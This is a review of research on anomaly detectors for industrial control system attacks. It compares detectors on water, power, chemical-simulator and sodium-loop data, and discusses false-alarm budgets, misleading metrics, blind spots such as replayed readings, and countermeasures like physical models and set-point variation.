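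Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to build a detector from normal data. They gave it a description of the plant and tools for testing ideas against that data. The model proposed physical relations that ought to hold, such as the one between a pump's flow and the pressure rise across it. The tools fitted each relation to one part of the normal data and checked it on another, and the model revised the set until it gave few false alarms. The finished detector is a fixed list of about twenty formulas that runs without the language model. It flagged 87% of the attack samples, and 89% of the samples it flagged were attacks.

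The gain came mostly from concealed attacks. Daily demand and pumps switching on and off cause the largest variations in a water network. A moderate falsification is small compared with these, but large compared with the normal variation in the relation between two neighbouring pressures. On four concealed attacks, the new detector was in alarm 82% to 99% of the time, while none of the six standard detectors exceeded 36%.

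Although BATADAL has been public for years, prior knowledge of its attacks is unlikely to explain the language model's performance. Replacing the channel names with anonymous labels and cutting the plant description to one sentence lowered the F1 score only from 0.88 to 0.86. Keeping the full description but removing the tools lowered it by 0.28, which indicates that using the tools to test ideas on normal data mattered more than anything the model could remember.

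The new detector still missed most of one attack, which changed a tank level reading on its way to a controller while the reported level stayed in its normal band. The detector was in alarm for 19% of the attack's duration. Training only on normal data can generalise to new attacks, but this depends on whether the attack breaks a relation that the detector has learned precisely.

Other results are much less favourable. Zaro also trained two detectors on normal network traffic alone. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an isolation forest, which scores samples by how easily random splits separate them from the rest, detected 10.5% of attack traffic on average, and an autoencoder detected 4.6%. Both did worse than the supervised detectors did on attack families absent from their training data. The AUCs were about 0.9, so attacks usually looked more unusual than normal traffic, but most didn't look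 more unusual than the oddest 1% of normal traffic. Plants behave more regularly than office networks, so process data should be an easier case. On the laboratory power grid of Sen and colleagues, GeCo had the best balance between detection and false alarms of the detectors trained only on normal data, flagging 52% of attack samples and 11% of normal ones.

### What normal-only training depends on

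Detectors trained only on normal data don't need attack examples, but they do need a complete and clean record of normal operation, and it is hard to know when a record is complete. Wolsing and colleagues trained four such detectors on progressively smaller parts of the SWaT, WADI and BATADAL training data. On SWaT and BATADAL, about half the data was usually enough for nearly the best performance. On WADI, two of the detectors were still improving as the data approached the full training set. Performance often fell suddenly as data was removed, which suggests that the removed data contained one particular event the detector needed. That event seemed to differ between detectors.

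A fuller record of normal operation may also make some attacks harder to detect. A plant that makes several products has several kinds of normal operation, and Islam and Carden (2026) argue in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* that a single model of all of them must accept a wider range of data, which could include data from a subtle attack. The concern is reasonable, but in their tests on the Tennessee Eastman process, separate models for each product performed about as well as the single model on standard measures.

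A detector's performance also depends, less visibly, on its settings. Wolsing and colleagues tried up to 10,000 random combinations of settings for each detector. For TABOR, the best F1 score on SWaT was 0.79, but the median was 0.15. A simple detector that learns each sensor's minimum and maximum varied far less, with a best score of 0.82 and a median of 0.80. Finding the best settings requires labelled attacks, which a real plant doesn't have. Using settings that worked on another dataset did no better on average than choosing at random. The published score of a detector trained only on normal data may therefore depend heavily on the attacks researchers used to tune it.

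The training record may also contain attacks that nobody noticed. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured how this affects eleven normal-only detectors on SWaT. They added attack samples equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the normal training data, choosing them either at random or for their closeness to the average normal sample. Adding noise to some of the normal samples instead had little effect at the one noise level they tried. The table compares each detector's F1 score on clean training data with its score under the worst of these conditions.

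| Detector | What it compares a sample with | Clean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of a 30-step window | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| LOF | The density around nearby training samples | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| ABOD | The angles to nearby training samples | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Its own reconstruction of one sample | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| KNN | The fifth-nearest training sample | 0.85 | 0.20 |
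| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | The main directions of variation | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| HBOS | A histogram for each channel | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF | Clusters of training samples | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits of the training data | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MCD | A robust estimate of centre and spread | 0.73 | 0.60 |

About 12% of the samples are attacks, so an alarm that was always on would score 0.22. In their worst cases, LOF, ABOD and KNN scored no better than that. Contaminating the normal data with random attack samples amounting to just 1% of it, about 2,800 among 277,000, cut KNN's score from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44.

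A few attack samples in the training data can matter to KNN because it scores a new sample by its distance to the fifth-nearest training sample. Once the training data contain five samples from an attack, later samples from the same attack have close neighbours and look normal. PCA summarises all the training data in a few directions, which an extra 1% of samples barely changes. Most of the stable detectors performed worse than the others with clean training data, so they are not obviously the better choice. Contamination did not worsen the isolation forest's performance, but it missed 42% of attack samples even with clean training data.

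The size of these losses partly reflects how Ozbek and colleagues split the data. For ten of the eleven detectors, they divided the samples at random, so the attack samples they added to training came from the same 36 attacks as the test samples, and were often recorded within seconds of them. The experiment models well an intruder who was already active while the plant recorded its "normal" data and who later carries on in the same way. It probably overstates how much the detection of other kinds of attack would suffer. The random split also means that even the clean scores, including the 0.88 for LOF, do not measure detection of wholly unseen attacks, because the researchers chose each threshold using labelled samples from the attacks they then tested on.

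## Detection at a false-alarm rate operators can handle

A detector can flag every attack if its threshold is low enough, but it will then flag a lot of normal operation too. Control room operators have to check each false alarm, and they can handle only a limited number. A working plant therefore needs to know the detection rate a detector reaches within that limit, which published results often leave out.

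### From a percentage to a number of alarms

The same false-alarm rate creates more work for operators when the detector makes decisions more often. Blakely used data sampled every 30 seconds, so a detector that judges every sample makes 2,880 decisions a day.

| Time between decisions | Decisions a day | False alarms at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 a day | 864 a day | 4,320 a day |
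| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 a day | 29 a day | 144 a day |
| 10 minutes | 144 | 1 a week | 1.4 a day | 7 a day |

Whether operators can tolerate a given false-alarm rate depends on how often the detector produces a score. SWaT records one sample a second, so a detector that scores every sample at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would raise a false alarm about every 17 minutes. One of Blakely's neural detectors produces a score only about every ten minutes, so at the same rate it would raise about one a week.

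Blakely reports results mainly at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about three false alarms a day, which Blakely describes as few enough to argue about, and lets each site choose its own false-alarm budget. In the April 2026 project slides, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely still planned to report results at 1% and 5%. At 5%, the control room would get a false alarm every ten minutes on average.

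These figures count flagged samples, and that count can differ from the number of times operators are interrupted. Ten flagged samples in a row would probably reach the operators as one five-minute alarm, while ten scattered over a day would interrupt them ten times. *DQE* (2026), which proposes a new evaluation metric, points out that most existing metrics score the two cases identically.

### What the AUC and the best F1 score hide

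Suppose a detector watches one channel with Gaussian noise, and an attack raises the mean by two standard deviations. The detector's AUC is high, at 0.92, but it catches 37% of attack samples at a false-alarm rate of 1% and only 14% at 0.1%.

The AUC does not show this because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Rates up to 0.1% take up a thousandth of the width of the ROC plot, so they contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Two detectors with the same AUC can therefore catch very different shares of attack samples at a false-alarm rate operators can handle. If one detector scores 60% of attack samples above all normal data and cannot tell the rest from normal, its AUC is 0.80 and it catches at least 60% of attack samples at any false-alarm rate. A Gaussian detector with the same AUC catches 3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

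A detector can also have a high AUC without anyone having found a usable threshold for it. In the test by Shi and colleagues, four detectors flagged about 80% of normal SWaT samples, yet three of them had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85.

The F1 score is calculated at a single threshold, but researchers often choose that threshold by trying every value on the labelled test data and keeping the one with the highest F1. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) does this and defends it as a way to compare the quality of anomaly scores without the effect of a poorly chosen threshold. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a plant has no labelled attacks to choose a threshold with, and might not want the resulting threshold anyway. If 12% of the samples in the Gaussian example are attacks, as in SWaT, the best F1 score is 0.64. At that threshold, the detector catches 65% of attack samples and flags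 5.3% of normal ones, or about 150 false alarms a day at 30-second sampling.

Picking the best of several runs inflates scores further. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, generated scores without using any information about where the anomalies were, and compared them with six real detectors on 250 single-channel series. A single run of these uninformed scores reached 90% of the best real detector's AUC on 4% of the series, but the best of 41 runs did so on 60%. The area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate, was much harder to inflate this way, as the share rose only from 2% to 8%. Lyu also reproduced an older result about "point adjustment", a convention that counts a whole anomaly as detected once a detector flags any sample in it. Under that convention, random scores got an F1 of 0.89 on synthetic data.

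Plain accuracy is an even worse measure. *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (Lenz, Raab and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of sorting continuous readings into categories for a detector. With one method, the detector had an accuracy of 77% but a detection rate that rounds to zero.

### The Argonne experiment

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory in the US used the AUC themselves in an earlier study, *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025). They tested four detectors on data from a facility that circulates liquid sodium, as some reactor designs do. Change-point detection had the highest average AUC, 0.785, and an autoencoder had the lowest, 0.580. The researchers suggested that attacks with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 are detectable enough for automated responses. In the Gaussian example, even a detector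 with an AUC of 0.85 catches only 5% of attack samples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

In October 2026, Blakely reported detection at fixed false-alarm rates instead, and asked whether results from a simulator carry over to a real plant. The plant was a sodium test loop with 143 channels and the simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process with 53. The 11 detectors came from four families:

- The classical detectors were PCA, an isolation forest, change-point detection and Hotelling's T², which measures how far a sample is from the normal average while allowing for channels that vary together.
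- The neural detectors were an autoencoder and a recurrent forecasting network.
- The dependency detectors, a Bayesian network and a detector that tracks relations between pairs of channels, look for broken relations.
- The causal detectors were three methods that learn a graph of which channels influence which.

Each detector was trained only on normal data from the process it would monitor. It used the same settings on both processes and was run with five random seeds.

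Blakely derived nine disturbances from a hazard analysis of the plant, which identified ways a compromised sensor or controller could make a control action unsafe. One makes small set-point changes that an operator might make, and another replays old readings in place of live ones. Each specifies its targets by role, for example a flow and a pressure that should respond to it, so the same disturbance can run on two plants with no equipment in common. Seven of the nine ran on both processes, and the simulator lacks the equipment for the other two.

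This improves on comparisons that use each process's own faults. In those comparisons, a detector might do worse on the plant because of the plant's data or just because the plant's faults are harder to detect.

However, the attacks are synthetic. Blakely wrote them into copies of recorded data, so the controllers never reacted to them. When a real intruder changes a valve command, the rest of the plant responds, which could make the attack easier or harder to detect.

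#### Why the results come from tier 2

Each disturbance comes in four severity tiers, defined relative to what is normal for the channel. Let ℓ be the bottom of a channel's admissible range and S the width of that range. For most disturbances, the magnitude is

x = ℓ + S·b,

where b is a random number from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The tiers differ mainly in the shape of this distribution. For one simulator channel that Blakely gives as an example, the magnitudes in tier 1 have a standard deviation of 5% of the range, the same as the channel's normal variation. In tier 2 the figure is 17%. In tier 3 it is 37%, and most values are close to one end of the range or the other. Tier 4 has nearly the same shape as tier 3 but extends the range at both ends by ten of the channel's normal standard deviations.

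Blakely reports the main results at tier 2 because that is where a plant would most need a learned detector. Tier 1 disturbances look like normal variation by design, so missing them is little evidence of a detector's quality. Tiers 3 and 4 push values to or past the limits, where an ordinary limit alarm should help. Tier 2 disturbances often go well outside normal operation but never leave the admissible range, so they don't trigger a limit alarm.

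The reasoning about tiers 3 and 4 was only partly right. Blakely tested a limit alarm, which never raised a false alarm. On a disturbance that pins sensors to extreme values, it flagged 67% of samples at tier 3 and 83% at tier 4. But its median detection rate over the eight disturbances it could monitor was zero at tier 3 and 11% at tier 4, so most of the severe disturbances also need something better than a limit alarm.

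The ranges are estimates. The plant has no declared limits for individual channels, so Blakely derived them from its recorded data, and did the same for all but two of the simulator's channels. A tier 2 value is plausible for its channel, but the study does not show that an attacker could physically produce it or that it would cause damage.

### How detection changed on the plant

The table gives the detection rate of the best detector in each family at tier 2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Each cell lists the result for the plant first and the simulator second.

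| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated thermocouple changes | 100% / – | 12% / – | 2% / – | 100% / – |
| Flow oscillation | 6% / 100% | 1% / 34% | 0% / 84% | 4% / 100% |
| Imitation of operator actions | 100% / 100% | 12% / 1% | 2% / 1% | 65%* / 100% |
| Unstable control loop | 100% / 100% | 1% / 90% | 2% / 95% | 100%* / 100% |
| Changes that respect physical relations | 100% / 100% | 2% / 41%* | 2% / 100% | 9%* / 83%* |
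| Sensors pinned to extreme values | 100% / – | 10% / – | 2% / – | 0% / – |
| Loss of sensor precision | 100% / 100% | 0% / 79% | 100% / 100% | 7% / 100% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 100% / 100% | 10% / 100% | 2% / 100% | 17%* / 100% |

A dash marks a disturbance that the simulator could not run. An asterisk marks a result that changes by more than six percentage points when one of the five seeds is left out.

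Over the seven shared disturbances, the best neural result averages 49% on the simulator and 4% on the plant. The average for classical methods falls much less, from 86% to 72%, and almost all of that drop comes from flow oscillation. The average for causal methods falls from 83% to 29%, and the average for dependency methods falls from 69% to 15%.

The classical results are impressive for a limit of three false alarms a day, but they somewhat overstate the family's performance. Each cell shows the family's best detector for that disturbance, and the classical family has four to choose from. The other families effectively have two each, because Blakely excluded one causal method whose scores took too few distinct values. A plant cannot know which detector will suit the next attack, and running all four classical detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could produce up to 12 false alarms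 a day.

The neural detectors' low detection rates are per sample, so a detector can miss most of a disturbance's samples and still alert operators to it. A detector that judged every sample and caught 12% of them would raise about 14 alarms during an hour-long disturbance, which operators used to three a day would probably notice. One that caught 1% would raise about one alarm, which they could not distinguish from a false alarm.

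No detector family caught any of the replayed readings, for reasons that depend on what the scores measure. None of Blakely's disturbances adapts to a detector. But an attacker who could choose any disturbance in this table would choose replay, so every family's worst-case detection rate would be zero.

### How much of the drop comes from leaving the simulator

Because the experiment used only one plant and one simulator, it cannot separate the effect of simulation from other differences between a sodium loop and a chemical process. Some of the drop could also come from the detectors' settings. Four detectors, including both neural ones, average the 30 largest channel scores, which is more than half of the simulator's channels but a fifth of the plant's. The causal detectors and the Bayesian network received at most 30 channels, so they may have been unable to detect disturbances in the channels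 left out.

Blakely also never tuned the neural networks' own settings. The comparison is fair in that no detector got special treatment on either process, but it doesn't show how well a carefully tuned neural detector would do on the plant.

Another comparison found a similar gap with equipment and process faults. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 methods on the simulator and on a pilot distillation plant with 34 sensors and actuators, run with three chemical systems. The average F1 score was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the plant, and the average area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.906 to 0.361.

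The plant scores are even weaker than they look. Between 25% and 41% of the test samples were anomalous, so an alarm that was always on would have an average F1 of about 0.50 by the usual definition. Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlapping time intervals, so their scores are only roughly comparable with that 0.50.

They attribute the gap to three features of real plants. Faults develop gradually, while the simulator's faults are often sudden steps. Controllers compensate for a fault and hide part of its effect. Sensor noise is 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. The first feature may not apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose a sudden or gradual change, but sensor noise and controllers affect attack data too.

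Hartung and colleagues, unlike Blakely, found that the best deep-learning method beat the best classical one on all three chemical systems, with an average F1 of 0.624 against 0.562. But they had 26 deep methods to choose from and only four classical ones. Their *Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) ranks the classical group fourth of six by average F1 and first by average area under the precision–recall curve. Neither study settles whether neural or classical detectors are better on real plants.

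Both studies also cover mainly steady operation. Blakely divided the plant record into 2,796 segments, of which 96.4% were steady and none were startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better than classical ones in a plant that often changes its operating state, because a fixed linear model would fit such a plant badly, but the experiment does not test this.

### Whether the best detector stays the best

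A simulator might still help a plant choose a detector, even if it exaggerates every detector's performance. Blakely tested this by ranking the detectors on each process and comparing the rankings with Kendall's tau. This coefficient is based on how many pairs of detectors the two rankings place in the same order and how many they place in opposite orders, with a correction for ties. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

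At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, tau was 0.54, and about 22% of detector pairs swapped order between the processes. Tau was positive at all five false-alarm rates Blakely examined, although at 5% the confidence interval included zero. These rankings combine all four tiers. With tier 2 alone, the average tau dropped to 0.23, and randomly relabelling the detectors would produce a value at least that high about 16% of the time. Blakely claims a positive association but not a statistically significant one.

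The detectors' ranking changed more between disturbances than between processes. The median tau between two disturbances on the same process was 0.42 on the plant and 0.48 on the simulator, while the median for the same disturbance on the two processes was 0.60. The detector that performs best in a trial on a plant's own equipment may therefore be the wrong one for an attack that the trial did not include.

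Hartung and colleagues' rankings carried over much less well from the simulator to the plant. One forecasting network ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on the simulator, first on two of the plant's chemical systems and 28th on the third. Their published scores give a Spearman rank correlation of about 0.10 between F1 on the simulator and average F1 on the plant. The same coefficient for Blakely's detectors is 0.65 at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Blakely suggests that Hartung and colleagues' rankings changed because the faults differed between processes, which would fit the finding that detector rankings change with the disturbance.

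### Staying within the budget

Blakely calculated false-alarm rates on the same period of normal operation that the detectors were trained on. These rates measure how well a detector separates a disturbance from normal data it has already seen, but not how many false alarms it would raise the following month. Overfitting would probably make the neural detectors look better than they are, since a network that has memorised normal data gives that data low anomaly scores, which allows a lower alarm threshold. Blakely did not measure this effect.

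Shi and colleagues' results on SWaT show that the false-alarm rate can change greatly in later operation. To address this, they tried continually updating the estimate of normal behaviour in five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, a third industrial testbed. Every hour, they recalculated the mean and covariance of the residuals from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier, and they paused the updates when alarms were frequent.

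Updating everything raised the average AUC only slightly, from 0.751 to 0.759, but some individual results changed much more, in both directions. The AUC of GDN, a forecasting network that learns a graph of the channels, rose from 0.450 to 0.785 on WADI, while GeCo's fell from 0.887 to 0.518 on SWaT. Updating during a long attack can train the detector to treat the attack as normal.

Shi and colleagues raised the average to 0.809 by updating only the detectors whose residuals had stayed high for most of the recording. Choosing detectors this way requires no attack labels, but they used complete recordings, so a running plant could not do it in quite the same way.

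A detector can also raise more false alarms than operators could reasonably handle. Lenz and colleagues tried using a language model as a detector on SWaT, hoping to avoid setting parameters by hand. Monitoring the whole plant needed more than the 96 GB of graphics memory on their computing node, so they gave the model one subprocess at a time. In every subprocess except the fifth, where the readings vary relatively little, it raised alarms almost constantly, which hid the attacks. They also could not follow the model's reasoning, so they had no good way to tell which alarms were real.

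This was an exploratory test of one way to use a language model. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues got much better results on BATADAL with formulas that a language model wrote in advance.

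## What a detector's score measures and what it misses

Some attacks don't change a detector's score. Lowering the threshold doesn't help catch them, because the detector will then flag normal samples as often as attacked ones. These blind spots follow from how the detector calculates its score, so an engineer can often predict them from the formula alone.

### Three properties a detector can check

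In *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), Erba and Tippenhauer propose that detectors trained on process data check some combination of statistical, temporal and spatial consistency. A channel is statistically consistent if it takes its usual values, and temporally consistent if it changes over time in its usual way. Channels are spatially consistent if their values are compatible with one another.

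MinMax, the minimum-and-maximum detector in Wolsing and colleagues' experiments, checks only whether values stay within their usual range. PCA can check values and the relations between them from single samples, but it needs several consecutive samples to check how they change over time.

Suppose the tank's level reading stays at exactly 50.0 cm for ten minutes while 0.10 cubic metres flow in and 0.08 flow out each minute. The tank has gained 0.2 cubic metres, so the level should have risen by 10 cm. MinMax would miss this because the reading is well within its range, but a detector that has learned how level and flow are related would have a large residual. The table compares the frozen reading with three other false ones.

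| Level reading | Values | Change over time | Relation to the flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at 50.0 cm | Normal | Too still, since a real sensor has some noise | 10 cm too low after ten minutes |
| 3 cm too high throughout | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Old level readings replayed | Normal | Normal | Wrong if the flows are different now |
| Old readings of all channels replayed | Normal | Normal | Normal |

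The 3 cm error is consistent with the flow meter readings because the flows determine only how much the level changes. To find the error, a detector needs a channel that depends on the depth itself, such as the pressure at the bottom of the tank.

Even when a detector could check a property, it may not have learned to. Erba and Tippenhauer tested six published detectors and found that several had learned how the data are distributed rather than how the plant behaves.

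### Offsets and frozen sensors

Blakely's comparison of a sodium loop and a simulator has a clear example of a blind spot. Change-point detection scores a channel by its latest change, the change in that change and the recent variance. Adding a constant c to every reading affects none of these, since

(xₜ + c) − (xₜ₋₁ + c) = xₜ − xₜ₋₁.

The disturbance that respects physical relations adds a constant offset to the reading. The reading jumps once, when the offset begins, and after that there is no change for change-point detection to detect. On the plant, change-point detection had an AUC of 0.500 for this disturbance, equal to chance, at all four severity tiers. On the simulator, its AUC stayed within 0.001 of chance at tiers 1 to 3 but fell to 0.445 at tier 4, and Blakely has no explanation for the drop. The other three classical detectors use the values themselves, and the best of them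 detected every sample at tier 2.

Change-point detection had an even lower AUC, between 0.440 and 0.447, on the disturbance that pins sensors to extreme values. A pinned sensor gets a lower score than a healthy one because its readings don't vary at all, while a healthy sensor's readings always vary a little from noise. The AUC probably stays close to 0.5 because the detector averages the 30 largest of 143 channel scores. When the scores of pinned channels drop, channels that are behaving normally replace them in the average.

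PCA separated the pinned samples from normal data perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Hotelling's T² reached 0.992 and the autoencoder 0.965. But a detector can still miss attacks when its score measures a relevant quantity. At tier 2, neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the pinned samples at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

Change-point detection had an AUC of 1.000 on four other disturbances, so it is not a poor detector in general. Blakely expects other detectors based on rates of change to have the same two blind spots, but didn't test any.

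In April 2026, before these results, Blakely proposed a broader hypothesis that each main type of detector examines the data at a single time scale and so, however well tuned, would miss changes that are acceptable one by one but add up. The results don't settle this. The best classical detectors caught every sample of the slow sensor drift at tier 2, which counts against the hypothesis, but that disturbance also included dropouts, which may be what the detectors picked up.

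### Why replay went undetected

Blakely doesn't explain why every detector family missed the replayed readings, but the reason is that they were real readings from normal operation, so each channel had its usual values and changed in its usual way. If an attacker replays all channels together, the relations between them hold too, because they held when the plant recorded the data. The attack data then has the same distribution as normal data, so any detector's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which at 0.1% rounds to 0%.

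If the replay covers only some channels, a detector can compare them with the live ones. In this experiment there was little mismatch to detect, because the plant was in steady operation almost throughout and old readings would usually have fitted current conditions. Blakely also inserted the replay into data recorded during normal operation, so the replayed readings didn't conceal any change in the process.

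*Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) points out that replayed measurements can remain plausible after the process has diverged from them. In a real attack, any channel the attacker has not replayed might then show the difference. So 0% is a realistic figure for a replay that covers every affected channel, but may be too pessimistic for one that doesn't.

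The BATADAL results support this. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' formulas gave scores 10 to 100 times the alarm threshold on concealed attacks that the standard detectors barely registered.

### More detectors or more sensors

Two detectors with different blind spots can each catch attacks that the other misses. Blakely's results might suggest that a few classical detectors are enough, but Blakely warns that this is safe only if they don't all measure the same kind of quantity. An average detection rate can hide these blind spots, because one detector may catch every attack of a kind that another misses entirely.

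Adding a second detector means accepting more false alarms or raising the threshold. If two detectors equally share a total false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each is allowed 0.05%. In the earlier example of one channel with Gaussian noise, this cuts the detection rate for a shift of 3 from 46% to 39%. That is a modest loss if the second detector catches attacks the first one misses. It doesn't help when both detectors miss the same attack, as with a complete replay.

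An independent sensor can help there because it gives a reading the attacker doesn't control. In the tank, this could be a second level sensor with its own wiring and recorder. If both sensors reported through the same controller, an attacker who compromised it could falsify both readings. The plant has to buy and maintain the extra equipment, and can't do so for every channel.

*AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Vilim and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper option, the virtual sensor, which uses nearby measurements and conservation laws to calculate a quantity that isn't measured directly. For example, if a pipe splits in two, the flow in one branch is the total minus the flow in the other. Virtual sensors let a detector check more of the plant without new hardware, but an attacker who falsifies the readings used in the calculation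 also changes the result.

### Physical models

Blakely, Vilim and colleagues use virtual sensors in PRO-AID, an existing diagnostic system that calculates a residual for each of its mass, momentum and energy balances. If a residual stays outside its uncertainty band, some sensor, component or command is not behaving as the model assumes.

They applied this approach to a heat exchanger in Argonne's sodium loop. One check used the log mean temperature difference,

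ΔT_LM = (ΔT₁ − ΔT₂) / ln(ΔT₁ / ΔT₂),

where ΔT₁ and ΔT₂ are the temperature differences between the hot and cold sodium at the two ends of the exchanger. In steady operation, the heat transferred is roughly proportional to ΔT_LM, so the temperatures have to fit together. With differences of 40 °C and 20 °C, for instance, ΔT_LM is 28.9 °C. If one sensor reads 5 °C too high and turns the 20 into 25, it becomes 31.9 °C.

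This check exposed a false 5 °C rise in one thermocouple's reading, but barely reacted when the researchers altered two thermocouples' readings together. They expect other balances to reveal the second attack. They also noticed that a heater stayed on when the reported temperature was well above its set point, which contradicts the control logic. They give no detection or false-alarm rates, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method would work in service.

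A physical model makes it harder to falsify some of the readings, but it doesn't detect the replay of a complete recording of normal operation, because that recording satisfies every conservation law. Blakely, Vilim and colleagues argue that physical laws provide a ground truth that attackers cannot rewrite. This is true of the plant, but a detector receives only the readings, which an attacker can replace.

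Physical models also need enough sensors to close each balance, and their calculations can be computationally demanding for real-time use. Someone also has to maintain the equations, and Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues leave open how to revise theirs when the plant's layout, operating conditions or sensors change. However, their list of formulas is short enough for an engineer to review before anyone relies on it.

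### Small changes to set points

Replayed data satisfy every relation that held when the plant recorded them, so a defender can try to create one that didn't exist then. *DynaMark* (2025) describes watermarking as a common way to detect replay. The control system adds a small random signal, known only to the defender, to its commands. Genuine measurements show the plant's response to the current signal, which is missing from replayed measurements.

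A watermark is itself a disturbance and makes control worse, according to *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026). A designer therefore has to balance detection against control performance.

Dynamic watermarking also requires a model of how the plant behaves, which many plants don't have. In *Revealing Ongoing Sensor Attacks in Industrial Control System via Setpoint Modification*, Dai, He and colleagues avoid this requirement by varying the set points instead. Set points usually stay constant, so a detector never learns how the measurements follow them. They add small random changes to the set points, train the detector on normal data recorded this way, and use it to check whether later measurements follow the changes. If the target level in a tank moves from 50.0 to 50.3 cm, a genuine reading should follow it, while a replayed one should not.

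For a linear process, they prove that the defender can test a sensor this way. Let the measured quantity follow

xₖ₊₁ = a xₖ + b uₖ + wₖ₊₁,

where u is the command to the actuator and w is random noise with variance σ_w². The controller is a standard PID controller, which sets its command from the current error, its accumulation and its rate of change. Changing the set point by Δsₖ adds βΔsₖ to the command, where β depends on the controller's settings. If gₖ is the command without that addition, then

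xₖ₊₁ − a xₖ − b gₖ = bβΔsₖ + wₖ₊₁.

The defender knows Δsₖ and can make two checks. Over a long period, the mean square of the left-hand side should be b²β²σ_s² + σ_w², where σ_s² is the variance of the set-point changes. That mean square should drop to σ_w² once the defender subtracts bβΔsₖ from the left-hand side. A sensor that passes both checks must have an average squared distortion of zero. Because this is a long-run average, the proof doesn't establish how soon the defender would notice an attack or rule out a brief one.

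Dai and colleagues tested the idea on the nonlinear Tennessee Eastman simulator, using nine attacks on the reactor-level sensor and changing the reactor-level set point once an hour. For TranAD, a transformer-based detector, the AUC rose from 0.871 to 0.985 on replays, from 0.952 to 0.996 on injected false values, and from 0.925 to 0.931 on blocked readings. An isolation forest gained little, going from 0.562 to 0.587 on replays. Changing the set point makes a relation visible, but the detector must still be able to learn it.

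The results were more mixed when the attacker could choose any sensor. With seven set points changing, TranAD's AUC rose for 11 of 15 attacks and fell for four, including one replay attack. The average rose from 0.629 to 0.689, which is still low. AUCs don't show how much the method would help at a false-alarm rate operators can handle.

In the simulator, varying the reactor-level set point raised running costs only slightly, from $113.92 to $113.94 an hour. Dai and colleagues call this an increase of 2.42%, but it is only about 0.02%. They don't report the cost of varying all seven set points. A real plant may also have to keep some set points fixed for safety or product quality. The method offers little protection against an intruder who can read the changes from the controller or the operators' interface, because it depends on keeping them secret.

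### Finding the source of a miss

Sometimes a detector performs poorly even though the readings contain evidence of an attack. Shi and colleagues propose checking for three causes in order: an outdated model of normal operation, weak separation between attacks and normal data, and a poor scoring rule or threshold. They applied these checks to all 15 combinations of their five detectors and three datasets.

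They first check the model of normal behavior, because an outdated model distorts the other two checks. The model here consists of the mean and covariance of the training residuals. For each hour of the recording, they compute the median of e, which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. They divide this median by p/2, the average value e should have if the model still fits, where p is the number of residuals. They then take the median of these ratios over all hours. If it is below 3, they keep the model, and if it is above 10, they consider an update.

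None of the 15 combinations fell between those limits. Eight scored below 2, and updating the model lowered the AUC for all of them. Seven scored above 60, including one at 78 million. Updating helped four of these and slightly worsened the other three, which were all on SWaT. The check is therefore quite good at finding models that shouldn't be updated, but a high score doesn't guarantee that an update will help.

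TranAD showed weak separation between attacks and normal operation on SWaT. Its AUC stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 with every model of normal behavior that Shi and colleagues tried, largely because of one very long attack. With that attack excluded, updating the model raised the AUC from 0.542 to 0.666. Weak separation calls for a different score or detector, but the residuals may still contain evidence of an attack, since reducing dozens of them to a single score discards much of their information.

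A poor threshold and an outdated model of normal behavior can both cause a high false-alarm rate. NSIBF and GDN were two of the four detectors that flagged about 80% of normal samples on SWaT. Switching to a threshold that followed recent scores was alone enough to lower NSIBF's false-alarm rate to 3.3%, with a detection rate of 71.1%. The same change left GDN with a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and a detection rate of only 16.4%, while updating its model of normal behavior gave 1.3% and 35.1%.

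Detection also depends on the scoring rule. Shi and colleagues kept GDN's residuals on HAI but replaced a scoring rule like GDN's own with the Mahalanobis score. The detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1% rose from 43.3% to 67.1%. However, when they set thresholds on normal data for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the Mahalanobis score produced a rate of 2.19%, compared with 0.51% for the older rule.

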